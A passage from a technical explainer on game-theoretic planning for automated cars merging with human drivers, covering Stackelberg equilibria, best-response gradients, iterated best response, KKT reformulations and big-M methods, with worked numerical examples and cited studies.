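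Under quantal response, the follower is more likely to choose the better option but doesn't always do so, which turns the jump into a gradual change. Suppose the driver yields with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta(1-u^2)})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent driver. With $\beta = 1$, a solver starting at 0.5 now reaches the minimum near $u = 1.52$, with an expected cost of 1.79. With $\beta = 5$, the minimum is near 1.29, at a cost of 0.94, but the gradient at 0.5 again leads the solver back to 0. A more consistent driver therefore makes it harder for a local solver to find the actions that would get the driver to yield.

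For collision limits, a cautious designer would want the pessimistic rule, because a plan isn't safe if it depends on an indifferent driver yielding. But Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that, with a fixed number of follower variables, the pessimistic version of a linear problem is strongly NP-hard, while the optimistic version can be solved in polynomial time. The difference arises because, under the pessimistic rule, the leader's limits on the follower's response must hold for every tied response. If the number of those limits is also fixed, the pessimistic version can be solved in polynomial time too.

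When the game runs over many steps and players react as they go, the last player's rule for responding may jump, which can leave the player who moves just before with a cost that has no minimum. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria* that this can happen even if every player's cost is convex. An equilibrium does exist if every player's rule is continuous and the options are closed and bounded, but they note that conditions that guarantee existence are generally hard to establish.

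### When the follower has two ways out

So far we have assumed that the follower always finds its best response. On the road, finding it is itself difficult, because a driver whose path conflicts with a merging car can usually either speed up and pass in front or slow down and drop in behind. Both are reasonable, but the average of the two trajectories would put the cars in the same place, so the driver's allowed trajectories don't form a convex set.

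Suppose the two cars must be at least 10 metres apart when the merging car enters the lane, and the other driver would be 2 metres ahead at that moment at constant speed. Let the driver's cost be $(y-2)^2$, where $y$ is how many metres ahead of the merging car the driver ends up. Going in front gives $y = 10$ and a cost of 64, while dropping behind gives $y = -10$ and a cost of 144. A local solver that starts from a braking trajectory will settle on $-10$, because every small change from there either raises the cost or makes the gap too small. The planner then evaluates the merge as if the driver will drop behind, although the driver's best response is to accelerate and go in front.

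When a predict-then-plan solver stops at a local optimum, the car still gets a plan it can drive, though not the best one. In a nested problem, stopping at a local optimum of the follower's problem gives the leader a wrong prediction of the follower's response, so the leader also miscalculates the cost of its own plan.

A small change in the leader's plan can also switch the other driver's best response. If the merging car arrives a little earlier, so that holding speed would leave the other driver 1 metre behind, dropping back has a cost of 81 and going in front has a cost of 121. Planners often save time by starting each search from the previous solution, but here that search would stay on the side where it began and miss the switch.

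The equations of motion are also nonlinear. A car's change of position depends on its speed multiplied by the cosine or sine of its heading, so the average of two possible trajectories isn't generally one a car could follow. Suppose one car heads 30 degrees to the left at 10 metres per second and another heads 30 degrees to the right at the same speed. Their average heading is straight ahead and their average speed is 10 metres per second, but the midpoint between them advances at only 8.7 metres per second, which the equations of motion don't allow for a car with that heading and speed.

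Solvers for games with realistic vehicles therefore compute solutions that meet a weaker condition than a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues compute a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain by a sufficiently small change to its action. If a player has several local minima, their definition accepts any of them. A solution may therefore have a driver brake even though that driver would do better by speeding past.

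Even local equilibria can be hard to reach. Zenati and colleagues describe how gradient-based best-response methods may diverge, cycle, or stop at points that are not equilibria. Their own algorithm reached a valid local equilibrium in all 500 of their non-convex test problems, in a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the next-fastest methods that also succeeded every time. These were general mathematical problems, not traffic scenes, but the results suggest that the search for a local solution has become fairly dependable. Determining whether a better solution exists elsewhere is still difficult.

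### More variables and more cars

Dynamic programming can avoid local optima because it considers every state, working backwards from the end of the horizon. For each state, it computes the follower's reply to each of the leader's actions, then finds the leader's best action and stores the resulting costs for use at the step before. The result is a feedback policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the planner first has to divide them into a grid, and Li and colleagues note that this often makes the computation intractable.

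Two cars with four state variables each have eight variables in total. At 20 values per variable, the grid has $20^8 = 2.56 \times 10^{10}$ joint states. Storing one four-byte number for each takes about 100 gigabytes. If each car can choose from 25 combinations of steering and acceleration, there are 625 pairs to evaluate in every state, or $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ evaluations per time step. At a billion evaluations per second, one step would take almost four and a half hours, and a horizon of 30 steps would take five and a half days.

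The grid would still be too coarse. Twenty values spread over 60 metres of road are about 3 metres apart, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers only 2 metres in a 0.2-second step. Adding a third car multiplies the number of states by 160,000. Some planners do use grids, but only after reducing the game to a few variables.

Exact dynamic programming can solve a game efficiently, without a grid, when the motion is linear, the costs are quadratic, and there are no further limits. This works because each player's remaining cost is then a quadratic function that a small matrix can describe. Real traffic falls outside this class because of steering and collision limits, but many approximate methods replace the real game with a series of linear-quadratic ones.

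Planners that search over trajectories don't need a grid either, since a trajectory of 30 steps with two inputs per step is only 60 numbers per car. But they can't check every trajectory, because with 25 input combinations at each step, one car alone has about $10^{42}$ of them.

Extra cars also change the kind of problem the leader has to solve. Suppose two drivers, one behind the other, are in the lane that the automated car wants to enter. The one behind will brake if the one in front does, and the one in front may be reluctant to brake with somebody close behind. For each plan $u$, the leader now needs a pair of responses that fit each other as well as $u$:

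$$v_1 \in \arg\min_{v} J_1(u, v, v_2), \qquad v_2 \in \arg\min_{v} J_2(u, v_1, v).$$

This is a Nash equilibrium between the followers, inside the leader's problem. Several pairs of actions may satisfy both conditions, and the leader's cost depends on which pair the followers end up with. Naming a leader removed this ambiguity from the two-car merge, but it can return among the followers.

Li and colleagues avoid this by having all players choose in a fixed order, each anticipating the choices of those after it. This restores a definite answer but adds a level of nesting for every car. In linear games of this form, each added player can also raise the worst-case complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Traffic doesn't determine the order, and three followers could move in six different orders.

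### A fifth of a second, and a driver nobody knows

Burger and colleagues use a time step of 0.2 seconds, so a planner that replanned at every step would have roughly that long to compute each plan. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres in that time. A perfect plan that took ten seconds to compute would not be ready until after the merge was over.

Suppose that computing one best response for the other driver takes 5 milliseconds, so the planner can do 40 of these computations in a cycle, one after the other. The simplest way to find how the driver's response depends on the plan is to change each of the leader's 60 inputs slightly and recompute the response each time. Including the response to the original plan, that takes 61 computations, or about 0.3 seconds, so the cycle ends before the planner has improved its plan. Faster processors and parallel computation ease this limit,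 as do methods that calculate how the response changes without recomputing it 60 times.

A Nash equilibrium would be a convenient substitute, but how close it comes to the Stackelberg equilibrium depends on the game. In the quadratic merge, using it would have raised the leader's cost by only about a tenth, but Li and colleagues construct a game with quadratic costs in which the two equilibria can be arbitrarily far apart.

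A planner cannot determine what the other driver wants just by using more computing power. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020), Yoo and Langari object to Kita's model of merging because the competing driver may not act as the solution prescribes, since that driver may be considering factors that the other car cannot take into account. A planner could prepare for many types of driver at once, but it would have to compute a best response for each. Sadigh's reward model has five features, so if each feature's weight could take five values, there would be 3,125 types of driver and as many best responses to compute for every plan.

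Planning for the average driver takes less computation, but it can go badly wrong where drivers' responses change abruptly. In the yielding example, suppose the cost of yielding varies uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 across drivers, instead of always being 1. A push of 1 is right for the average driver, but half of all drivers will not yield to it, so the leader's expected cost is 2. If the planner accounts for the whole range, it pushes at 1.22, everybody yields, and the cost is 0.75. If each driver's cost were known in advance, the planner could push just hard enough every time, and the leader's average cost would be 0.5. The difference of 0.25 comes from not knowing the driver's preference, so even unlimited computing time would not remove it.

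### An exact answer to a coarser problem

A nested game with only a few options is easy to solve exactly. Suppose each driver chooses one of five accelerations and holds it for the whole horizon. The planner can simulate all 25 pairs, find the follower's best reply to each of its own five options, and then choose the option that turns out best for itself. It needs no starting guess and can't get stuck in a local optimum. Jumps in the follower's reply don't cause problems, and if two replies have equal values, the planner can detect the tie and settle it by either rule. Even with a third car, there are only 125 combinations.

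Yoo and Langari also use their game only to make decisions. Their Stackelberg model determines where a driver goes and which vehicle to follow. A separate routine computes a smooth trajectory, and simple feedback controllers handle the steering and speed.

Constant accelerations leave out much of what happens in a merge. A driver who starts at 10 metres per second and brakes at a constant 2 metres per second squared stops after five seconds, but a driver making room might brake briefly and then speed up again. If both drivers can change their acceleration once a second over a six-second horizon, the number of pairs of plans rises from 25 to 244 million. With changes every 0.2 seconds, each car has about $10^{21}$ plans.

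In the coarser version of the yielding example, the leader can only push at 0, 0.75 or 1.5, with costs of 3, 3.28 and 1.125. It chooses 1.5. Pushing is the correct decision, which the local solver failed to find, but the cost is more than twice that of a push just above 1.

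## Following the gradient through the other driver's response

A planner that uses continuous steering and acceleration, rather than a few fixed accelerations, can usually find only a local optimum. It starts from some plan, works out which small change would improve its objective once the other driver has responded, makes that change and repeats. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) brought this method to driving. Its autonomous car merged in front of a human driver to make the driver slow down, blocked two lanes to move the driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone having programmed them as signals.

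### From a game with hidden rewards to a single planner

Sadigh's dissertation, which gives the method in full, begins with a much harder game. Its state is $s = (x, \theta_R, \theta_H)$, where $x$ is the physical state and $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ are the parameters of the autonomous car's and the human driver's rewards. Both know where the cars are and how fast they are going, but the car can't observe $\theta_H$ and the driver can't observe $\theta_R$, so each has to infer the other's aims from behaviour. Sadigh knew of no method that solved such games with continuous states and actions.

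Sadigh's planner therefore uses an estimate of $\theta_H$ learned in advance by inverse reinforcement learning, and treats it as exact. The car doesn't have to infer $\theta_H$ while driving, so it has no reason to act just to see how the driver reacts. In a later chapter of the dissertation, the car does probe a driver's style in this way. The planner also looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. The problem is still a game, because each driver's best plan depends on the other's.

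To break that loop, Sadigh assumes that drivers don't work out how the car will respond to them. A driver extrapolates the car's plan from its motion so far, takes this extrapolation $\tilde u_R$ as fixed, and chooses a best response to it. Sadigh then sets $\tilde u_R = u_R$, which means the driver's extrapolation matches the car's actual plan. The driver's response becomes a function of that plan, and the car faces the leader's problem defined earlier.

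Setting $\tilde u_R = u_R$ is the most doubtful of these steps. A driver who extrapolates from past motion can react to a lane change only after it begins, but in the model the driver can start braking a second before the car moves over. Sadigh defends the step by pointing to the short horizon, but concedes that the model would not work with an adversarial driver.

Engineers call a machine underactuated if it has fewer motors than ways of moving. A crane operator moves the trolley directly but can move the swinging load only by moving the trolley. Sadigh describes the two cars as an underactuated system in which the planner sets the automated car's inputs and can influence the human driver's inputs only through them. The analogy is limited because an equation gives the swing of the load, while the planner has to solve an optimisation problem each time it predicts what the driver will do.

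### The slope of a best response

To lower $J_L(u, v^*(u))$ step by step, the planner needs its total derivative, the sum of the direct term $\partial J_L/\partial u$ and the influence term $(\partial J_L/\partial v)(dv^*/du)$.

Software can compute both partial derivatives of $J_L$ from the formula for the cost. The slope $dv^*/du$ is harder to compute because $v^*$ is the result of an optimisation and has no formula to differentiate. Implicit differentiation gives the slope from a condition that the best response must satisfy.

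At the follower's best response, the follower's cost has zero slope in $v$:

$$\frac{\partial J_F}{\partial v}\big(u, v^*(u)\big) = 0.$$

This holds for every $u$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $u$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $u$ must be zero too. Since $u$ appears both directly and inside $v^*$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v^2}\,\frac{dv^*}{du} + \frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v\,\partial u} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dv^*}{du} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v\,\partial u}.$$

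The mixed derivative measures how much a change in the leader's plan changes the slope of the follower's cost with respect to $v$. The curvature $\partial^2 J_F/\partial v^2$ measures how quickly the follower's cost rises away from its minimum. A driver with a sharply curved cost strongly prefers one response and adjusts it only a little when the slope changes.

In the quadratic merge, $J_F = v^2 + (u-v)^2$ and its slope in $v$ is $4v - 2u$. The curvature is 4 and the mixed derivative is −2, so $dv^*/du = -\tfrac14 \times (-2) = \tfrac12$, matching $v^* = u/2$. At the Nash pair, $u = 4/3$ and $v = 2/3$, the direct term $\partial J_L/\partial u$ is zero and the influence term is $-\tfrac43 \times \tfrac12 = -\tfrac23$, which matches the earlier result. If the planner starts there and uses gradient descent on the total derivative with a step size of 0.2, $u$ becomes 1.47, 1.53 and then 1.57,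 and each step halves the distance to the Stackelberg push of 1.6.

With 30 steps of steering and acceleration, $u$ and $v$ have 60 entries each, and both second derivatives are 60-by-60 matrices. Implicit differentiation then requires finding one best response and solving 60 linear equations, instead of finding 61 best responses. A laptop solves a system of that size in well under a millisecond, so finding the best response takes almost all the time. Sadigh passes the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of the leader's objective from successive gradients and uses it to choose better steps. The dissertation describes the planner's speed as close to real time.

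### When the formula fails

If the follower's curvature is zero, the formula divides by zero. The driver whose cost of yielding was $v + (1-v)u^2$ is an example, because that cost is a straight line in $v$. One repair, called regularisation, adds a small curved term to the follower's cost. With $\tau\,[v\ln v + (1-v)\ln(1-v)]$ added, the best response becomes

$$v_\tau(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-u^2)/\tau}},$$

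which is the quantal response from before with $\beta = 1/\tau$. The implicit formula now works and gives a slope of $2u\,v_\tau(1-v_\tau)/\tau$. At $u = 1$ this is 0.5 for $\tau = 1$, 2.5 for $\tau = 0.2$ and 50 for $\tau = 0.01$. The closer the regularised driver is to the original one, the more of the response takes place in a narrow band around $u = 1$.

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses a regularised follower in this way. It proves that the response is continuously differentiable for every positive $\tau$ and follows the gradient from several random starting points, which improves the chance of ending up on the right side of a steep band. To save time, it starts each search for the follower's response from the previous response.

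Hard limits cause a different error. Suppose the main-lane driver in the quadratic merge can make way by at most 0.5. For any push above 1, the driver is already at the limit, so the true slope is zero, but the curvature and the mixed derivative haven't changed and the formula still returns ½. A planner that relies on it will stop at a push of 1.5, with a cost of 1.25, when the best push is 1.25, with a cost of 1.125. It pushes too hard because it expects the other driver to make more room than the limit allows. Sadigh's derivation assumes an unconstrained follower and treats collisions and road edges as penalties in the reward. Modeling a follower with hard limits requires conditions that account for them.

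The zero-slope condition holds at every local minimum of the follower's cost, but also at any maximum. Checking that the curvature is positive rules out a maximum, but local checks like this can't show whether there is a better response elsewhere. If the solver has found a response in which the follower drops behind, when going in front would be better for the follower, the formula gives the slope of that response. Where the best response jumps from one minimum to another, the formula gives only the slope on the current side of the jump.

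Sadigh's planner handles one human driver, and she says in her dissertation that it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several react to one another. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong with two followers. The first follower chooses $v_1$ to minimise $\tfrac12(u+\epsilon)v_1^2 + v_1v_2$, where $u$ is the leader's action and $\epsilon$ is a constant. Setting the slope in $v_1$ to zero gives $v_2 = -(u+\epsilon)v_1$, and the game has many equilibria along that line. If $v_1$ stays fixed while $u$ rises, $v_2$ changes at the rate $-v_1$. It falls if $v_1 = 1$ and rises if $v_1 = -1$, so the sign of the leader's gradient can depend on which equilibrium the followers are in.

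### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people, two women and eight men, with at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car had a reward for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed, much like the reward learned from human driving. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term that rewarded the car for having some effect on the human driver.

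| Starting position | Added reward | What the car did | Effect on drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, separate lanes | Low speed for the human's car | Merged in front | Slower: $F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$ |
| Highway, same lane, human behind | Human further left, or further right | Occupied two lanes | Moved as intended: $F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$ |
| Intersection | Human crosses first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often: $\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$ |

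The $F$ and $\chi^2$ values measure the size of the difference between conditions relative to chance variation, and $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if the reward had no effect. In the two-lane scenario, the shifts to the left ($p < 0.0001$) and to the right ($p < 0.001$) were both statistically significant in follow-up comparisons with the control condition.

The second number in each pair of brackets is far larger than ten because each driver contributed many measurements. The results leave little doubt that these ten people responded to the car, but ten is a small sample of drivers.

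The study also provides indirect evidence for the influence term. The added rewards in the highway scenarios depend only on the speed or position of the human's car, which the human controls. If the planner had held the human's inputs fixed during its search, these rewards would have been constant, and the car would have driven the same way in both conditions. The difference in its driving must therefore have come from the human's predicted response. Fisac and colleagues later compared planners with and without the influence term directly.

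Real drivers shifted in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver, who followed the model exactly. Sadigh attributes the gap to people not acting exactly as the model predicts. The study measured whether the car could change what people did, not whether anyone arrived sooner. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

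Some newer planners explicitly allow for errors in the predicted response. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) criticises earlier game-theoretic work for assuming that the planner knows the follower's best response accurately. Its overtaking planner predicts how the human driver will adjust speed as the automated car moves sideways. It tunes this prediction to the most common decisions in real driving data, and uses statistics from such data to account for drivers who deviate from it.

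### Taking turns instead

In iterated best response, the planner finds its own best plan given its current prediction of the other driver's plan, then finds the other driver's best plan given that, and repeats until neither plan changes. Each step is an ordinary optimisation problem with one decision-maker, and none requires the gradient of the other driver's response.

In the quadratic merge, each round replaces $u$ with $1 + u/4$, so the rounds converge to the Nash push of $4/3$. More rounds won't bring the push to 1.6, because the planner holds $v$ fixed whenever it improves $u$ and so drops the influence term.

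Whether the rounds settle down depends on how strongly the players react to each other. Each round multiplies the distance from the Nash pair by the product of the two players' slopes, and by the implicit formula this product is

$$\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 J_L}{\partial u\,\partial v}\cdot\dfrac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v\,\partial u}}{\dfrac{\partial^2 J_L}{\partial u^2}\cdot\dfrac{\partial^2 J_F}{\partial v^2}} = \frac{(-2)(-2)}{4\cdot 4} = \frac14.$$

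The plans converge, at least when they start near the equilibrium, if the product of the two drivers' response slopes is between −1 and 1. At exactly −1, they alternate between two values indefinitely, and outside that range they diverge. If each driver overreacted by 1.2 units for every unit of the other's movement, the product would be 1.44, and an initial error of 0.1 would grow to about 0.9 in six rounds. *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics* (2023) derives conditions for any number of players under which best-response play contracts, meaning that paths from any two starting points draw together. Proving contraction can also show that the equilibrium is robust to delays and noise.

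The rounds can also cycle when the options are discrete. Suppose a car wants to overtake on whichever side is open, and the car in front wants to block it. If the car behind goes left, the one in front blocks the left. The car behind then goes right, the one in front blocks the right, and the car behind switches back to the left. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, so the rounds cannot converge.

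*A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that runs iterated best response 20 times a second. Each drone computes a fixed number of rounds for both players, without waiting for convergence, then optimises its own plan once more. With no rounds, the planner only plans around a forecast, so the number of rounds sets how far it takes the rival's reactions into account.

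In a race, though, plain iterated best response never produces blocking. A drone wants to finish ahead of its rival, but with the rival's plan held fixed, it can't affect the rival's progress. Spica and colleagues restore part of this influence using the multiplier for the collision limit, which a solver produces when it optimises the rival's plan. The multiplier measures how much further the rival would get if the limit were slightly looser. They use it to estimate how the rival's best achievable progress changes with the drone's own path, and add a reward for reducing that progress. When the drones are far apart, the multiplier is zero and each flies as fast as it can. When the limit binds, the drone gains by getting in the way. This method takes less computation than the implicit formula because it needs the change in the rival's progress, not the change in the rival's plan. If the rounds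 converge and both drones obey the same collision limit, the plans satisfy the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

Spica and colleagues prefer Nash equilibria because, in racing and in driving, neither side knows the other's plan in advance. They believe a Stackelberg model could make a planner overly conservative. That concern makes sense in a race, where a rival who sees the plan will use it against the planner. In the merge, a crash also hurts the follower, and the Stackelberg leader is the more assertive planner.

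According to *SGTP* (2026), a planner for races between several cars, methods that solve each turn with a local optimiser converge unpredictably or to results that depend on the starting guess. *SGTP* instead samples many control sequences in parallel on a graphics processor, simulates them all, and takes the feasible trajectory with the lowest cost as the approximate best response.

BIBeR, the planner in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reweights candidate trajectories instead of using continuous optimisation. It generates 128 candidates for its own car and takes five for each nearby car from a neural network. In each round, every car's candidates gain or lose weight according to how well they score against the other cars' currently weighted candidates. BIBeR also checks whether the game or the original forecast better explains how each car has moved, and changes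 a car's weights more slowly if the game has explained its movement badly.

A few rounds are enough. On a set of randomly chosen scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving, BIBeR scored 89.9 out of 100 after one round, 90.4 after two and 90.9 after ten, while the runtime rose from 183 to 257 milliseconds. (The score before any round was 61.9, but at that stage the planner gives all its own candidates equal weight and picks a very timid one, so the first jump says little about the value of the game.)

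A fairer comparison is with SPDM, the planner that supplies BIBeR's candidates but assumes that other cars hold their speed. In simulated traffic controlled by a learned model, BIBeR's game raised the score from SPDM's 63.4 to 70.0 on 30 difficult lane changes, where cars had to make room for each other, but lowered it from 89.5 to 86.5 on the randomly chosen scenarios.

BIBeR also scored higher on 80 complex scenarios with a network that predicts each car separately (55.6) than with one that predicts all cars jointly (49.4). Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the interaction is resolved, and the planner can't change it. Even separate forecasts restrict the game, because a car can respond only with one of its five predicted trajectories, and more rounds won't add one that makes room if none of the five does.

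### Keeping the influence term

The main objection to the implicit formula is that it needs second derivatives and a matrix inversion, which take too much time and memory when there are many variables. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) raises this objection and proposes a method for several followers that uses only first derivatives. The problem hardly matters for a single merge, with its 60-by-60 matrix, but it would for a follower with many thousands of variables.

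In the quadratic merge, the planner can estimate the influence term using only first derivatives. It computes the follower's best response twice, once to $J_F$ and once to $J_F + 0.01\,J_L$, as if the follower cared slightly about the leader. At $u = 4/3$ the two responses are 0.6667 and 0.6700. The slope of $J_F$ with respect to $u$ is $2(u-v)$, which changes by −0.0066 from the first response to the second. Dividing this change by 0.01 gives −0.66, close to the exact influence term of −2/3.

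Zenati and colleagues compared methods with and without the influence term from 500 random starting points in one game, where each player chooses a single number. The leader's cost is $(u-1)^2 + 0.6uv + 0.15v^2$, and the follower's is $(v-h)^2 + 0.1v^4$ with $h = 0.8u - 0.2u^3$. Implicit differentiation reached the leader's local optimum from every starting point. Three methods that omit the influence term never did, although one of them computes the follower's best response in every iteration. All three stopped with the total derivative still at 0.213. They had evidently converged to the Nash equilibrium, which is at about $u = 0.84$ and $v = 0.53$, because the influence term there is also 0.213.

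Zenati and colleagues' algorithm borrows from sliding-mode control, a technique for forcing a machine onto a desired path and holding it there. An ordinary gradient step shrinks as the slope shrinks, so progress slows near the optimum. Their algorithm adds a correction that stays the same size until the plan very nearly satisfies both players' zero-slope conditions. It also uses second derivatives to cancel the effect of each player's step on the other's condition.

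This algorithm took a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for implicit differentiation. Part of that difference comes from the step size, which Zenati and colleagues set to 0.0135 for every method. At that size, a plain gradient step in this game removes only about 2.5 percent of the remaining error, so shrinking the error 100,000-fold takes roughly 450 iterations. With longer steps, implicit differentiation would have needed far fewer iterations.

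## Replacing the follower's problem with its optimality conditions

The implicit formula failed when the main-lane driver reached a limit because it assumes that the follower's cost has zero slope at the best response. A driver held back by a limit could lower their cost by going past it, so the slope there needn't be zero. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-slope condition to problems with limits. A planner can add them to the leader's problem as constraints, which turns two nested problems into one.

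Suppose the follower minimises $J_F(u,v)$ subject to equations $h_i(u,v) = 0$, such as the equations of motion, and inequalities $g_j(u,v) \le 0$, such as a limit on braking. Each equation gets a multiplier $\lambda_i$ and each inequality a multiplier $\mu_j$. A best response normally satisfies

$$\frac{\partial J_F}{\partial v} + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial v} + \sum_j \mu_j \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial v} = 0,$$

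$$h_i = 0, \qquad g_j \le 0, \qquad \mu_j \ge 0, \qquad \mu_j\, g_j = 0.$$

The first line is stationarity. If each limit is a wall, the follower's cost pushes $v$ against the walls, and $\mu_j$ is the force with which wall $j$ pushes back. Stationarity requires these forces to balance at a best response. The next two conditions, feasibility, require the response to obey the equations of motion and stay within the limits. The condition $\mu_j \ge 0$ means that a wall can push but not pull, and the last condition, complementarity, means that it pushes only when $v$ is touching it.

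The leader's problem becomes

$$\min_{u,\,v,\,\lambda,\,\mu}\; J_L(u,v) \quad \text{subject to the leader's own limits and the follower's KKT conditions.}$$

The solver now searches over both drivers' plans and the multipliers together, so it doesn't have to find the follower's best response to every leader plan it tries. Planners can also handle a Nash game this way by writing optimality conditions for each driver and solving them all at once, as Schwarting and colleagues do.

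### The merge with a limit

In the quadratic merge, suppose again that the main-lane driver can make way by at most 0.5. The follower's conditions are

$$4v - 2u + \mu = 0, \qquad v \le 0.5, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad \mu\,(v - 0.5) = 0.$$

Complementarity leaves two cases. If $\mu = 0$, then $v = u/2$, which satisfies the limit when $u \le 1$. If $v = 0.5$, then $\mu = 2u - 2$, which is nonnegative when $u \ge 1$. The driver's response $v$ therefore rises with the push $u$ until $u = 1$, then stays at $0.5$.

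In the first case, the leader's best push is 1, at a cost of 1.25. In the second, the leader minimises $(u-2)^2 + (u-0.5)^2$ and pushes at 1.25, with $\mu = 0.5$ and a cost of 1.125. This lower cost is the optimum that the implicit formula missed. As in the drone races, the multiplier measures how fast the follower's cost falls as the limit is raised, so raising the limit by 0.01 would reduce that cost by about 0.005. The influence term is zero on the flat part of the follower's response, so leading brings no advantage here, and the Nash pair is also $u = 1.25$ and $v = 0.5$.

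### Why complementarity is hard

With one limit, the planner can try both cases, active and inactive. With one limit at each of 30 steps, there are $2^{30}$ patterns of active and inactive limits, or about 1.07 billion. If acceleration has both an upper and a lower limit, the driver can be at either one or between them, which gives $3^{30}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$. Given the right pattern, the planner only has to solve an ordinary optimisation problem.

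Complementarity also violates the regularity conditions, or constraint qualifications, that standard solvers rely on. One common condition requires a direction that leads away from the boundaries of all active inequality constraints at once. In the merge, let $s = 0.5 - v$ be the distance to the limit. The solver must satisfy $s \ge 0$, $\mu \ge 0$ and $s\mu \le 0$, and at the optimum $s = 0$ and $\mu = 0.5$. Moving away from the boundary of $s \ge 0$ means increasing $s$, but that makes $s\mu$ positive and violates $s\mu \le 0$, so no such direction exists.

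Nurkanović and Leyffer (2025), in *A Globally Convergent Method for Computing B-stationary Points of Mathematical Programs*, explain that this condition fails at every feasible point, so the solver's own multipliers can grow without bound. In the merge, the multipliers on $s \ge 0$ and $s\mu \le 0$ push in opposite directions, so a solver can keep increasing both without changing the plan. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) warns that standard solvers may not find even a local optimum without special treatment of complementarity.

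### Relaxation, branching and binary variables

Relaxation replaces $\mu s = 0$ with $\mu s \le \varepsilon$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. Suppose the main-lane driver is already slowing and will make way by at least 0.7, with no upper limit. The driver's best response is then the larger of $u/2$ and 0.7, and the leader's optimum is still a push of 1.6, with 0.8 of room and a cost of 0.80. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the planner chooses a push of 1.55 and predicts 0.90 of room and a cost of 0.625. The driver actually yields 0.775, so the cost is again about 0.80. The relaxed conditions let the 0.7 minimum push the predicted response up even when that response is already 0.2 above it, so the leader's search finds a plan that relies on room the driver has no reason to give.

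With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the error in the predicted room is less than 0.003. Solvers therefore usually work through a series of problems with smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$, though the original difficulties return as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Nurkanović and Leyffer add that, without restrictive assumptions, such methods can stop at a plan that a small change would still improve.

Branch and bound keeps complementarity exact. As Salas describes it, the algorithm first solves the problem without complementarity. In the example with at least 0.7 of room, this gives $u = v = 2$ and a cost of zero, because the planner can assume the driver will give as much room as needed. This violates complementarity, since $\mu$ is 4 and the driver is 1.3 away from the limit, so the algorithm splits the problem in two. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives a push of 1.6 and a cost of 0.80. Setting $v = 0.7$ gives a push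 of 1.35 and a cost of 0.845, so the algorithm chooses the first branch. Adding conditions cannot lower the cost, so with many limits the algorithm can drop a whole branch as soon as its cost exceeds that of the best complete solution so far. In the worst case, it must examine all $2^m$ patterns for $m$ limits.

Zhang (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving*, used branch and bound for lane changes. The leader chooses its acceleration at each step and when to change lanes, after which the follower must stay behind it. For a fixed lane-change time, the follower's problem has linear motion, a quadratic cost and linear limits. To run the algorithm in real time, Zhang dropped the limits on how fast acceleration may change, tied related limits together to reduce the number of patterns, and solved the cases for different lane-change times in parallel.

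A mixed-integer solver can do the branching if each limit has a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1. The planner replaces complementarity with

$$\mu \le M(1-z), \qquad s \le Mz,$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $z = 1$ the multiplier is zero, and if $z = 0$ the driver is at the limit. The risk is that $M$ is too small. In the merge where the driver can yield at most 0.5, setting $M = 0.3$ rules out the correct multiplier of 0.5. The solver then returns a push of 1.15 at a cost of 1.145 and reports it as optimal.

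*Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (2018) calls for more research on choosing $M$ in power-system planning, where the big-M method is the most common. According to Salas, that paper's counterexample shows that natural rules for raising $M$ step by step can fail to find a valid value. For linear problems, checking whether a given $M$ is large enough is intractable in the worst case. But *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) proves that a planner can compute a valid $M$ efficiently, though it may be much larger than necessary.

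Nurkanović and Leyffer's method guesses a pattern, solves the ordinary problem that results, and then checks whether a different pattern would allow an improvement. In the merge with at most 0.5 of room, suppose the first guess is $\mu = 0$. The best push is then 1, at the bend, where $\mu$ and $s$ are both zero, so the planner can switch patterns without changing the plan. In a linear approximation that allows either pattern, the cost falls at a rate of 1 if the push rises while $v$ stays at 0.5. The method switches to the pattern that permits this and reaches 1.25. On two sets of general test problems, it succeeded more often than relaxation and mixed-integer solvers and was generally faster. It checks only small changes, so it doesn't guarantee the best plan overall.

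### When the KKT conditions give the wrong response

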